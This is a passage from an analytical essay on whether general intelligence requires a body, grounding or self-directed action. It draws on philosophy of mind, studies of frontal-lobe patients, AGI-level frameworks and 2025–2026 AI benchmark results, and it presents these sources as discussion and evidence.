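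A simplified calculation shows how the walker controls its own speed. Suppose it weighs 10 kilograms and descends 1 centimetre with each step. Gravity then adds about 1 joule per step (10 × 9.8 × 0.01 = 0.98). Suppose also that each impact removes 20 per cent of the machine's energy of motion. If K is that energy in joules just before a footfall, then just before the next one it will be:

0.8 × K + 1

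At 5 joules, the walker loses 1 joule and gains 1, so its speed stays the same. If a push raises its energy to 7 joules, the next values are 6.6, 6.3 and 6.0. If something lowers it to 3 joules, they are 3.4, 3.7 and 4.0. Either way, the walker drifts back toward 5 joules, provided it still has enough speed to swing over its front leg. The mass and shape of its legs return it to a steady speed, whereas an ordinary robot would have to measure its speed, compare it with a target and adjust its motors.

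Whether the legs compute the correction or make computing it unnecessary, the example shows that a suitable body can simplify the control of movement. It doesn't show that thinking needs a body, and a system that never walks wouldn't benefit. The walker is also highly specialised, since it stops on level ground. A closer parallel in human thought is using one's hands to solve a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a finding that children were better at working out a quarter of eight when they could move pieces of a pie around than when they could only look at them. But many adults can answer the same question in their heads.

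### Movement in the growth of thought

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget proposed a way that handling pie pieces could lead to mental arithmetic. He called the period from birth to about two years the sensorimotor stage, because he thought infants understand things through what they can do with them. To an infant, a rattle is something to grasp, shake and suck. During this stage children learn that objects still exist when out of sight, and that one action can be a means to another.

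Toward the end of the stage, children begin to carry out actions in their heads. When Piaget's daughter Lucienne was sixteen months old, he gave her a matchbox with a chain inside, open only a slit. She looked at the slit and opened and closed her mouth several times, wider and wider. Then she put a finger in the slit and pulled the box open. Piaget thought she was using her mouth to represent a wider opening because she couldn't yet picture the solution clearly or put it into words.

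In Piaget's theory, even logic and arithmetic grow out of actions that people have learned to perform mentally. This supports the weak form of the view, because a mathematician sitting still uses abilities that began in movement but no longer require it. The theory also predicts that children who can barely move or handle objects will have trouble developing general intelligence. But the theory describes human development, and a machine might acquire the same abilities in another way.

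In *Frames of Mind* (1983), Howard Gardner proposed seven separate intelligences, including bodily-kinesthetic intelligence, the ability to control one's movements and handle objects skilfully, as dancers and surgeons do. On this theory, a bodily skill such as dancing is a kind of intelligence in its own right, whether or not it helps people reason.

Gardner's theory only weakly supports the view that *general* intelligence needs a body, because he rejected the idea of a single general intelligence. Some of his evidence also counts against this view. People with apraxia, a condition that can follow brain damage, may understand a request to wave and be strong enough to do it, yet be unable to make the movement. Gardner took this as a sign that bodily intelligence is separate from the other intelligences. If people can lose it and keep the others, the others do not need it to keep working.

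### How words get their meaning

Another argument for a body starts from language. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in other Chinese words. Each definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings, as scholars have done with ancient scripts, because they know what people tend to write about. A person learning a first language this way would have nothing to start from. Harnad thought that a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position as the first-language learner, and that its symbols have meaning only for the people who read them.

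His solution was to connect some symbols to the senses. A system would first store copies of the patterns that things produce on its sensors, which would let it tell two horses apart. It would then learn which features of those patterns distinguish horses from everything else, and attach the name "horse" to them. It could learn other words from the ones it already had. If "horse" and "stripes" already have meanings, the system can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes without seeing a zebra.

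This requires sensors, but not obviously a body. A fixed camera could supply the patterns, although a system that could walk around a horse might learn its features faster. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) separates three things that people mean by grounding:

- Perceptual grounding comes from sensing the world and moving about in it.
- Causal-informational grounding comes from a reliable channel between the world and the system's internal states.
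- Social grounding comes from taking part in a community whose members give one another reasons.

Only perceptual grounding requires a body. A program could receive readings from thousands of rain gauges and use the word "rain" exactly when it is raining. It would have a reliable causal link to rain, even though it had never felt rain and could not move. The program would not know what rain feels like, but a definition of general intelligence that required the feeling would be about experience and not only about ability or action.

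*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* argues that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. People who have seen snow write about it, and the model draws on their words. On this account, a model adds nothing to that grounding and can only lose some of it by making things up. But people borrow grounding too, since most who can talk sensibly about quarks or Napoleon have had no direct contact with either and rely on a chain of other speakers. Unlike the models, people have also connected many words to the world themselves. Harnad's zebra example shows that a system needs some words of this kind, but not how many.

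Bakshi treats grounding as a constraint on general intelligence because a system whose symbols are connected only to one another would not represent what they mean. He also discusses China Miéville's novel *Embassytown* (2011), in which an alien language can describe only real situations, so its speakers have no metaphors or fiction. The novel suggests that words can be too closely tied to the world. A general intelligence must be able to talk about things it has never encountered, including things that don't exist.

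### Two arguments from January 2026

Two works from January 2026 draw opposite conclusions about whether grounding requires a body. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which came out of a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, argues roughly as follows:

1. All the agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies.
2. If intelligence means adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing world, many animals have it.
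3. The complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with the more advanced behaviour of humans.
4. So embodiment is probably necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for creating general intelligence.

It also suggests that a body would help because an agent that explores its surroundings, changes them and suffers the consequences can adapt using rewards and punishments that mean something to it.

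The second step makes the conclusion too easy to reach, because only living things survive and reproduce, and living things have bodies. The appeal to evolution has a similar problem. Evolution works on organisms, so any intelligence it produced would have a body whether or not intelligence needed one. The octopus's line separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, long before either had a large brain. That is evidence that intelligence can evolve more than once in very different bodies, but it is little evidence about whether engineers could build intelligence without a body.

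Ma and Narayanan reply to arguments of this kind that survival is only a difficult, long-lasting goal in a rich and changing environment, and that a digital agent could have an equally demanding one. They define intelligence by four properties, which they draw from five established definitions, including those of Wechsler, Chollet, and Legg and Hutter. They then argue that an agent could have each property without a body:

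| Property | Needs grounding? | How a digital agent could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Yes | Something outside its symbols makes some states better than others, and it works toward the better ones |
| Prediction | No | Language models predict text well enough to pass the Turing test |
| Understanding causes | Yes | It acts, for instance by using a software tool, and sees what changes |
| Learning from experience | Yes | It improves by trial and error, as programs have done in chess and Go |

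They conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment. As an example, they imagine a language model that has to earn a set amount of money online by a deadline. It sells code fixes and small programs, compares what each earns, and expands whatever works best. A cooperative human transfers money and gets past websites that block bots, but contributes no ideas.

The example still counts against the claim that an intelligent agent needs a body of its own, even though the agent relies on a human helper whenever it needs a body. Managers and paralysed people also rely on others to carry out physical tasks for them, and nobody credits those helpers with the planning.

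Ma and Narayanan's argument is weakest when it moves from intelligence to general intelligence. They describe intelligence as mastery of one's environment, so an agent in a digital environment needs no physical intuition. By that standard, a Go program that has mastered the board needs no other abilities either. An ordinary adult can tell whether a sofa will fit through a door, and a system that could not answer any such questions would have a large gap in its abilities. Ma and Narayanan also argue that a system could in theory learn physical intuition from images and sound, but they admit that this would be extremely inefficient and that having a body may be "the only tractable way" to do it. That comes close to accepting the weak form in practice for this part of human ability.

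Some of the disagreement is only about the meaning of "embodied". *NeuroAI and Beyond* counts simulated systems as embodied if they sense and act on a simulated world, while Ma and Narayanan reserve the term for physical presence. An artificial animal in a realistic simulation would be embodied only by the first definition, but both sides could accept that it might become intelligent. The disagreement about the agent that sells code online is substantive, because that agent has no shape, limbs or physical laws to deal with, even simulated ones.

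### Whether the body is a part or a cause

Defenders of the strong form have to show that the body is part of thinking and not just one of its causes. Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, argued that philosophers often conclude that something is part of thinking merely because it affects thinking. The heart affects filtration by pumping blood to the kidneys, but only the kidneys filter it. Adams and Aizawa were mainly criticizing philosophers who hold that a notebook or a pencil can be part of someone's mind, but their objection also applies to arms and legs. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they call the mistake the "coupling-constitution fallacy". They joke that, by this reasoning, a pencil could think that 2 + 2 = 4 because a mathematician was using it.

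Adams and Aizawa propose deciding what is part of thinking by looking for the kinds of process that distinguish it from everything else. They say these processes must involve states whose meaning doesn't depend on convention. The written word "cat" refers to cats because English speakers use it that way, while a thought about a cat needs no such agreement. They believe such processes happen to occur only in brains, but they don't think the skull matters in itself. They also hold that a computer running the same program as a human mind would not be thinking unless its states had meanings of their own. So their objection removes the body from the definition of thinking but keeps something close to Harnad's demand for grounding.

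One reply from defenders is that they don't count every cause of thinking as part of it, only things in a feedback loop with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who thinks by writing. The words on the page feed back into the next thought, while the scratching of the pencil is an effect that plays no role in the thinking. The entry also points out that something can be part of a thinking system even if no thinking happens inside it, as a single neuron is part of a brain.

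This is a reasonable answer to the kidney example. The heart is part of the system that cleans the blood, although the kidneys do the filtering. But a mechanical pump can replace the heart, and the kidneys will go on filtering. So even if the body is part of the system that makes humans intelligent, it doesn't follow that every generally intelligent system must have a body, which is the strong form of the view.

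Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, describe a more radical reply. By the usual standard, something is a constitutive part of thinking only if thinking could not exist without it. Some defenders reject this standard and count the body and surroundings as constitutive when they and the brain continuously affect one another. Newen and Gallagher's example is a belt with 30 small motors, of which only the one facing north vibrates. After wearing the belt for seven weeks, eight of nine participants reported a new sense of space. Their movements changed the vibrations, the vibrations changed how they found their way, and their brains adapted to the combination.

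The new standard makes it easier to call the body a part of human thinking, but it weakens the claim. If "constitutive" no longer means that thinking could not exist without the body, calling the body constitutive doesn't show that a system without one cannot be generally intelligent. The people who wore the belt, for example, were generally intelligent before they put it on. Many of the anatomical examples also fail to show that general intelligence needs a body. Newen and Gallagher note that people see depth over a wider area than horses do because human eyes face forward, so the position of the eyes helps to make up that kind of vision. But a person who loses an eye is no less intelligent, even though they see depth less well.

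The philosopher Andy Clark has defended the wider view of the mind against Adams and Aizawa, notably in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, which attributes much of the dispute to failures of communication. He argues that if a notebook does the same job for a forgetful man as memory does for other people, it deserves the same status as memory. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lawrence Shapiro objects that on this argument only the job matters, whatever the material. If a notebook can stand in for part of a brain, software could presumably stand in for part of a body.

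## The view that no single definition will do

Some researchers refuse to choose between ability, agency and embodiment when they define general intelligence. One group rates a system on several scales without combining the results. Another would replace or drop the term "AGI".

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, gives a reason to doubt that better evidence about AI will end the disagreement. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance but failed under definitions based on levels of capability, psychological profiles and the speed of learning. Under an economic definition, it could not be judged without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. Aguilera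 Briones did all the scoring alone, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight, but they show how the same evidence can support opposite answers.

### Levels of AGI

At Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, proposed a grid that rates how well a system performs and whether its abilities are narrow or general. These are some of their placements from 2023:

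| Level | Standard | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
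| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, a Go program | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In 2023 the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple programming but Emerging at mathematics and most other tasks, so their overall rating was "Emerging AGI".

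The grid places several rival definitions on one scale. The view of Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig that the leading language models of 2023 were already AGI corresponds to level 1, and the definition in OpenAI's charter corresponds to level 4. Morris and colleagues think level 2 fits many of the other definitions. The scale helps people who disagree about how much ability is enough, but not those who require a body or self-chosen goals, because every level measures ability.

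The comparison with skilled adults also makes level 2 hard to reach. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's programming with programmers' and its English with fluent speakers'. If many of the tasks took special training, an ordinary adult would probably reach only level 1. Since ordinary adults have general intelligence, level 1 in the general column would then be enough for general intelligence, and "Competent AGI" would be a higher standard.

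Morris and colleagues think that the ability to perform physical tasks makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI. They therefore leave embodiment out of their definition, though they allow that a system might need a body to learn what some cognitive tasks require.

"Levels of AGI" puts autonomy on a separate scale from ability, with six levels: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. A consultant does substantial work but only when a person calls on it, while an agent works entirely by itself. The levels describe how people use a system, so the same system can be a consultant in one office and a collaborator in another. Greater ability makes the higher levels practical, but people can still choose a lower one. Even when fully self-driving cars exist, for example, learners will need cars they must drive themselves. None of the levels requires a system to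 have its own goals, so the scale covers agency but not fully self-directed action.

Morris and colleagues did not provide a test for placing systems on their grid. They did not choose the tasks or say what share of them a system must pass, except that it would be very high and probably below 100 per cent. Their placements are therefore estimates. Burnell and colleagues later tried to remedy this weakness with a protocol for measuring ten faculties.

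### Four scales for agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, whereas the grid has only two columns for it. They rate agents from 0 to 5 on four scales:

- Autonomy is how far the system can act without outside direction or control.
- Efficacy is how much it can change its environment, and how much that environment matters to people.
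- Goal complexity runs from a single simple goal, through goals that the system must break into many parts, to goals that it generates itself.
- Generality is the range of tasks it can handle, from a single game to everything people can do cognitively.

They rated four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
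| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Morris and colleagues call AlphaGo "Virtuoso Narrow AI", because it plays Go better than at least 99 per cent of skilled players and does nothing else. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it a 3 for autonomy because it chooses its own moves, though people start and end the games. It gets a 1 for efficacy because it affects only the game, a 2 for goal complexity because it pursues one goal, winning, through a long series of moves, and a 1 for generality. This profile describes AlphaGo's agency in more detail than the grid does but barely reflects how well it plays, so a Go program of ordinary club strength might get nearly the same four scores.

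A body affects the efficacy rating. A system that can make only minor changes gets a 1 if it acts in a simulated world, a 2 if it works through people, and a 3 if it acts on physical objects itself. The generality scale covers only cognitive tasks, so a system could reach the top of it without a body. Self-chosen goals appear only at the top of the goal-complexity scale, so a software agent could have full autonomy while pursuing only its user's goals.

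Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on every scale except generality, where they tie. If the ratings are right, a system can become more of an agent without handling a wider range of tasks. But the ratings are two researchers' judgments, and their account doesn't fully separate the scales. The researchers write that more general agents can set their own objectives, which would make self-direction part of generality, although their definitions of the generality levels don't mention it.

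The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published a trial set of nine scales for comparing AI with human skills. They include language and problem solving, but also manipulating objects and robotic intelligence. A system without a body would score low on the last two, and readers could decide whether that mattered.

### A replacement for AGI

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that even people lack general intelligence. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history. Computers play far better than he does, and writing a program that can beat him is no longer particularly difficult. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that people are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good only by human standards.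 They think that evolution specialised people for tasks that mattered to survival, such as walking and seeing, and that people feel that their intelligence is general because they don't notice the tasks they can't do.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

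The reply is right that people are weak at some tasks, but this doesn't show that they lack general intelligence. "General" need not mean "unlimited" for minds, just as a general practitioner need not perform brain surgery. If ordinary adults are the agreed example of general intelligence, their weakness at chess shows only that general intelligence has limits.

Goldfeder and colleagues also require a definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent and testable, and they argue that the leading ones fail. They call the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because it describes human abilities as general. They call Legg and Hutter's infeasible because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem gives all problems equal weight, while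 Legg and Hutter's formula gives simpler environments more weight. The formula also gives every agent a score, whether or not any agent could do well everywhere.

They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. A system with it would be "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure the system by how fast it learns. This resembles Chollet's definition, except that they reject the word "general" and don't want human performance as the benchmark. They expect specialised systems to do best, and see no reason why the same AI should both predict how proteins fold and do the laundry.

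Replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" doesn't settle whether intelligence requires a body or goals of its own. A superhuman adaptable intelligence would need a body, or at least the ability to control one, because the tasks people can do include physical ones such as folding laundry, and Goldfeder and colleagues criticise Hassabis's definition of AGI for leaving those out. It wouldn't need its own goals, because people could choose what it learned. Anyone who disputes these answers about AGI can dispute them about the new term too. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes a task useful.

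### Values and commercial interests

Deciding which tasks are useful is a value judgment. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that definitions of AGI often hide such judgments. They compare intelligence to health because both words imply that some abilities or conditions are desirable. OpenAI's charter, for example, puts economic value first, while someone else might care more about artistic work or looking after children. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's formula as a definition that appears neutral. The formula supports their argument, because somebody has to choose its reference machine and so decide which environments count most.

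They also argue that the shared term creates an illusion of agreement about what researchers are trying to build. They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. They credit Morris and colleagues with making some of the disagreements explicit, and admit that they can't rule out a better definition. But they think the words "intelligence" and "general" raise such high expectations that even a careful definition will encourage exaggeration.

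The comparison with health also suggests a reply. Doctors still use the word "health" alongside more specific goals, such as lowering a patient's blood pressure, even though people disagree about what health includes. AI researchers could likewise stop treating AGI as their guiding goal and still ask whether a particular system has general intelligence.

Hanna and Bender (2025) make a more political argument in *The Myth of AGI*. They write that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic interests of the organisations trying to build it, and that promises of AGI help technology companies avoid accountability. They cite Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who said that people needn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change. They also cite a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

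The profit test is a bad definition of general intelligence, since a company might earn the required profit from a very narrow product. But one bad definition with a commercial purpose doesn't discredit the others. Gubrud introduced the term in a paper about arms races, and Hendrycks and colleagues took the abilities in their definition from psychology. Aguilera Briones concludes more carefully that a company's interest in a verdict makes its definition less suitable as a public standard, but not false. Hanna and Bender's description of chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words, is also outdated, since GPT-6 Astra learned to win unfamiliar games that contained no words.

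Other critics think AGI is the wrong thing to look for. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument that AI's effects will depend on its gradual spread through society, and that AGI is not a clear threshold anyone could act on. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, describes a proposal in *Science* by José Hernández-Orallo and six colleagues, who reject the idea of a single scale leading to human-level AI. They would ask whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit its role, whether working with it makes people more capable, and whether its use benefits society as a whole. A school choosing a tutoring program might learn more from these questions than from being told whether the program is AGI. But two of the three depend on how people use a system, so the answers could differ between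 schools even if the system's intelligence were the same.

### Whether a vague term can still be useful

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner thinks the term AGI no longer works, though she accepts that vague words such as "life" and "justice" can be useful. She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single thing from a distance but not from close up. When people began using the term in the early 2000s, it only had to mark a contrast with the specialised programs of the time. She thinks AI has now come close enough for the details to matter.

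Irving replied in June 2026 that people naturally disagree more about a boundary as they approach it, and that this doesn't show the concept was empty. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but not about horses or rocks. The reply is effective against the charge that "AGI" never meant anything, but less so against Toner's claim about how useful the term is now. Someone who studied only viruses would learn little from the word "alive" and would ask instead whether a virus can reproduce by itself or use energy.

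Vagueness is only part of the problem, because people in the dispute about AGI don't all mean the same quality. People can disagree about whether a man is tall even though they all mean his height. But a system might be far beyond the boundary in ability and nowhere near it in self-direction, and the parties would then disagree however much its ability improved.

### What a profile cannot do

A profile describes such a system accurately, but it doesn't give a yes or no on whether the system is AGI. Aguilera Briones points out that people need a fixed category to claim that AGI has arrived, to write a regulation that takes effect when it does, or to refer to AGI in a contract.

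Profiles also often don't show which of two systems is ahead. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) notes that intelligence can't grow exponentially, as some people predict, unless it has a single order from less to more. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales don't provide one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet equals or beats AlphaGo on all four, so it is ahead whatever weight each scale has. But the Waymo car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy and lower on generality. Only three of the six pairs in their table have a clear winner.

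Users can turn a profile into a threshold by choosing cut-offs. An inspector might require constant monitoring for any system that scores at least 4 on both autonomy and efficacy, which would cover the Waymo car but not the other three. Someone who defines AGI by ability might look only for a high generality score, while someone who thinks AGI must choose its own goals would also require a 5 for goal complexity. Each rule depends on a choice about what matters. The inspector's choice is easier to defend because it serves a known purpose, but it settles only which systems to monitor, not which are generally intelligent.

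## Whether thinking ability and self-directed action come apart

Evidence on whether high thinking ability can occur without self-directed action comes from brain injuries and AI systems. Some brain injuries change what people do more than what they know, and current AI systems solve clearly defined problems far better than they handle loosely described work. Both kinds of evidence are hard to interpret because a person or system that acts badly may also lack some thinking ability.

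### Patients who know what to do

The best-known case is an accountant, EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. Before his illness he was happily married, with two children, and a leader in his community, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* Surgery to remove a large tumour then damaged the underside and inner surface of both his frontal lobes. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports that he kept an IQ of over 130 and scored highly on tests of executive function, but could no longer do his job adequately and took hours over even fairly simple tasks. Choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* recounts that he divorced twice in two years, drifted through several jobs and went bankrupt in a risky business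 venture.

EVR's case shows that a person can keep a high IQ even when their everyday life collapses. He is a poor example of ability without self-directed action, because he still did things on his own initiative, such as going into business with a disreputable partner. He had lost the ability to choose well among his options and to get through a day's work.

In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess reported on three patients with frontal-lobe damage from head injuries. According to *Neuropsychology, social cognition and global functioning*, the patients did well on a wide range of standard tests but had marked difficulty with two new tasks that required them to organise their own behaviour.

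One was the Six Elements Test, described in *Personally salient, emotionally negative task contexts provoke goal neglect in depression*. Each person has to attempt six tasks within a time limit, following rules about the order. There isn't enough time to finish them, and nobody says when to switch. The patients could explain that they were supposed to move between tasks, but they were significantly less likely than healthy people to switch, and more likely to break the rules.

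The other task, the Multiple Errands Test, took place in a shopping street. The patients had to buy a few ordinary items, find out facts such as the price of tomatoes, and be at a certain place at a certain time. They could enter a shop only to buy something. They had to organise the errands themselves, whereas in an ordinary intelligence test the examiner does the organising. According to *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, Shallice and Burgess had noticed that standard tests rarely require people to organise their behaviour for more than a few minutes.

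These cases are famous but few. Newstead and colleagues screened more than 20,000 search results for work on this gap between knowing and doing, and found 28 relevant documents. Among these, nearly half of the academic texts published since 2000 were position articles, which relied on a handful of case studies from 1936 to 1986. Some cited other position articles as evidence.

### Patients who stop starting things

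Loss of initiative itself is a different condition, which doctors call abulia when it is moderate. In its most severe form, akinetic mutism, a patient lies awake and may follow people with their eyes, but hardly ever speaks or moves. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes a woman who spent months in this state after a stroke. When she recovered, she told him that she had had nothing to say and had not been struggling to speak. Her case can't show that thinking ability survives such a loss, because nobody could test her while it lasted.

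A milder condition is more informative. In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described patients with damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Left alone, these patients might do nothing for hours, and some said their minds were blank. They could do tasks that other people gave them, and at least some had normal scores on intelligence tests.

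These patients resemble the oracle most closely. If self-directed action is part of general intelligence, such a patient lost some of his general intelligence along with his initiative, even if he can still win at cards when his wife deals him a hand. A defender of that view could accept that the patient is less intelligent than he was. But then two people who have the same test results and solve the same problems when asked would differ in intelligence only because one of them waits to be asked.

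The patients kept their thinking abilities after losing initiative, much as Stephen Hawking kept his after losing movement. But they had acquired those abilities during decades of ordinary life in which they explored, played and chose things to learn, so their cases do not show that anyone could become intelligent without initiative.

### Whether their intelligence is intact

Whether EVR and similar patients kept their intelligence depends on the test used to measure it. Much of the Wechsler scale measures crystallised intelligence, such as vocabulary and general knowledge, which often survives brain damage. In 1995 John Duncan, Paul Burgess and Hazel Emslie gave frontal-lobe patients with high Wechsler scores a test of fluid intelligence, using unfamiliar puzzles about shapes. The patients scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the Wechsler scale, while healthy people showed no such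 drop. Duncan and his colleagues concluded that the frontal lobes matter a great deal for general intelligence, and that the usual IQ test did not detect the loss.

A later and larger comparison suggests the same. In *Strategy and suppression impairments after right lateral prefrontal and orbito-frontal lesions*, 25 patients with frontal lobe damage solved a median of 7 puzzles on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with a median of 10 among 28 healthy people of about the same age. Six of the patients had damage to the underside of the frontal lobes, one of the areas EVR's operation affected, and their median was also 7. These six took the tests about two and a half weeks after their injury or operation on average, so some of the loss may have been temporary. The patients' scores, which ranged from 1 to 11, also overlapped with the healthy people's, which ranged from 6 to 12.

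Normal scores can mislead in the other direction. *Prospective Memory Impairment and Executive Dysfunction in Prefrontal Lobe Damaged Patients* reports that two patients scored 35 and 34 on an easier set of puzzles, the same as healthy people's averages. But the maximum score is 36 and almost everyone does well on the test, so it would miss a moderate loss of reasoning.

In 2010, María Roca and colleagues tested how much a loss of fluid intelligence could explain the difficulties of patients with frontal lobe damage. They compared the patients with healthy people on several tests of executive function, then compared them again after matching the two groups for fluid intelligence. The patients' deficit disappeared on some widely used tests, such as sorting cards by a rule that keeps changing. It remained on others, including the Hotel Task, in which people have 15 minutes to try five jobs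 connected with running a hotel and must divide their time evenly among them without any reminder.

The Hotel Task is much closer to an ordinary working day than card sorting is, so Roca's result suggests that something separate from reasoning ability helps people manage their own activity. But this may still be a cognitive ability. Burnell and colleagues, for example, count keeping to a goal as one. *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* includes a study of an adapted Six Elements Test in which patients with damage to the left frontal lobe failed because they broke the rules while carrying out their plans, not because they planned badly. On Burnell and colleagues' definition, these patients have uneven cognitive abilities, and their difficulty isn't evidence that agency lies outside intelligence.

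Laplane's patients are better evidence than EVR that thinking ability and self-directed action can be separate, because they had trouble starting and another person could get them started. A reminder to begin would have done little for EVR, whose trouble came after starting.

### Ability and personality

The same question arises about people without brain injuries. If self-directed action were closely tied to thinking ability, people with high test scores would tend to get more done without supervision. Psychologists measure a similar trait called conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised, hard-working and reliable. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have generally found that its overall correlation with general mental ability is close to zero, so test scores barely predict how diligent a person will be.

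The largest of these analyses, by Kevin Stanek and Deniz Ones in 2023, combined more than 60,000 correlations between personality traits and abilities. Some of the narrower traits within conscientiousness were considerably related to particular abilities, so an overall figure can mislead. Conscientiousness is also an imperfect measure of initiative. A clerk who completes every form perfectly and never suggests a change is conscientious but shows little initiative. Such studies also exclude people with no initiative at all, because they don't volunteer for research. The studies therefore show that ability and drive vary fairly independently within the ordinary range, but they can't show that either would remain if the other were absent.

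### One model on two kinds of work

AI systems allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can give the same model both kinds of task. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems with computer-checkable answers. The AGI Society lists this beside the model's 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of automated work, and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, another test for agents. The 56-point gap between the first two scores does not measure how far ability exceeds agency, because nobody has put the tests on a common scale of difficulty. A skilled office worker might score close to zero on the mathematics and well above 41 per cent on the office work.

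The research organisation Epoch AI used its own staff's work as the standard for judging AI models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye report in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two newest models did not meet the standard either.

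The evaluation group METR found a similar pattern that month in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But they are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

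OpenAI's figures for its own research don't fit a simple contrast between closed and open work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but at only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing complex code for running models. Checking a training run resembles the nurse's work on the ward, because both depend on noticing that something is wrong. A system that lacked agency should do better at writing code to a specification than at this kind of monitoring, which is the opposite of what OpenAI found.

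### Time horizons

METR also measures the length of task a model can handle, in hours of work for a human expert. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and the 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five. These figures describe the difficulty of the task, though people often mistake them for how long the model can work by itself.

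The 80 per cent horizon is much shorter. For OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 the two figures were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*. METR obtains them by fitting a curve to the model's results, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / T)^b)

p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, T is the 50 per cent horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two figures give a b of about 0.8. With that value, the curve predicts that GPT-5 would succeed at about 27 per cent of tasks that take an expert eight hours.

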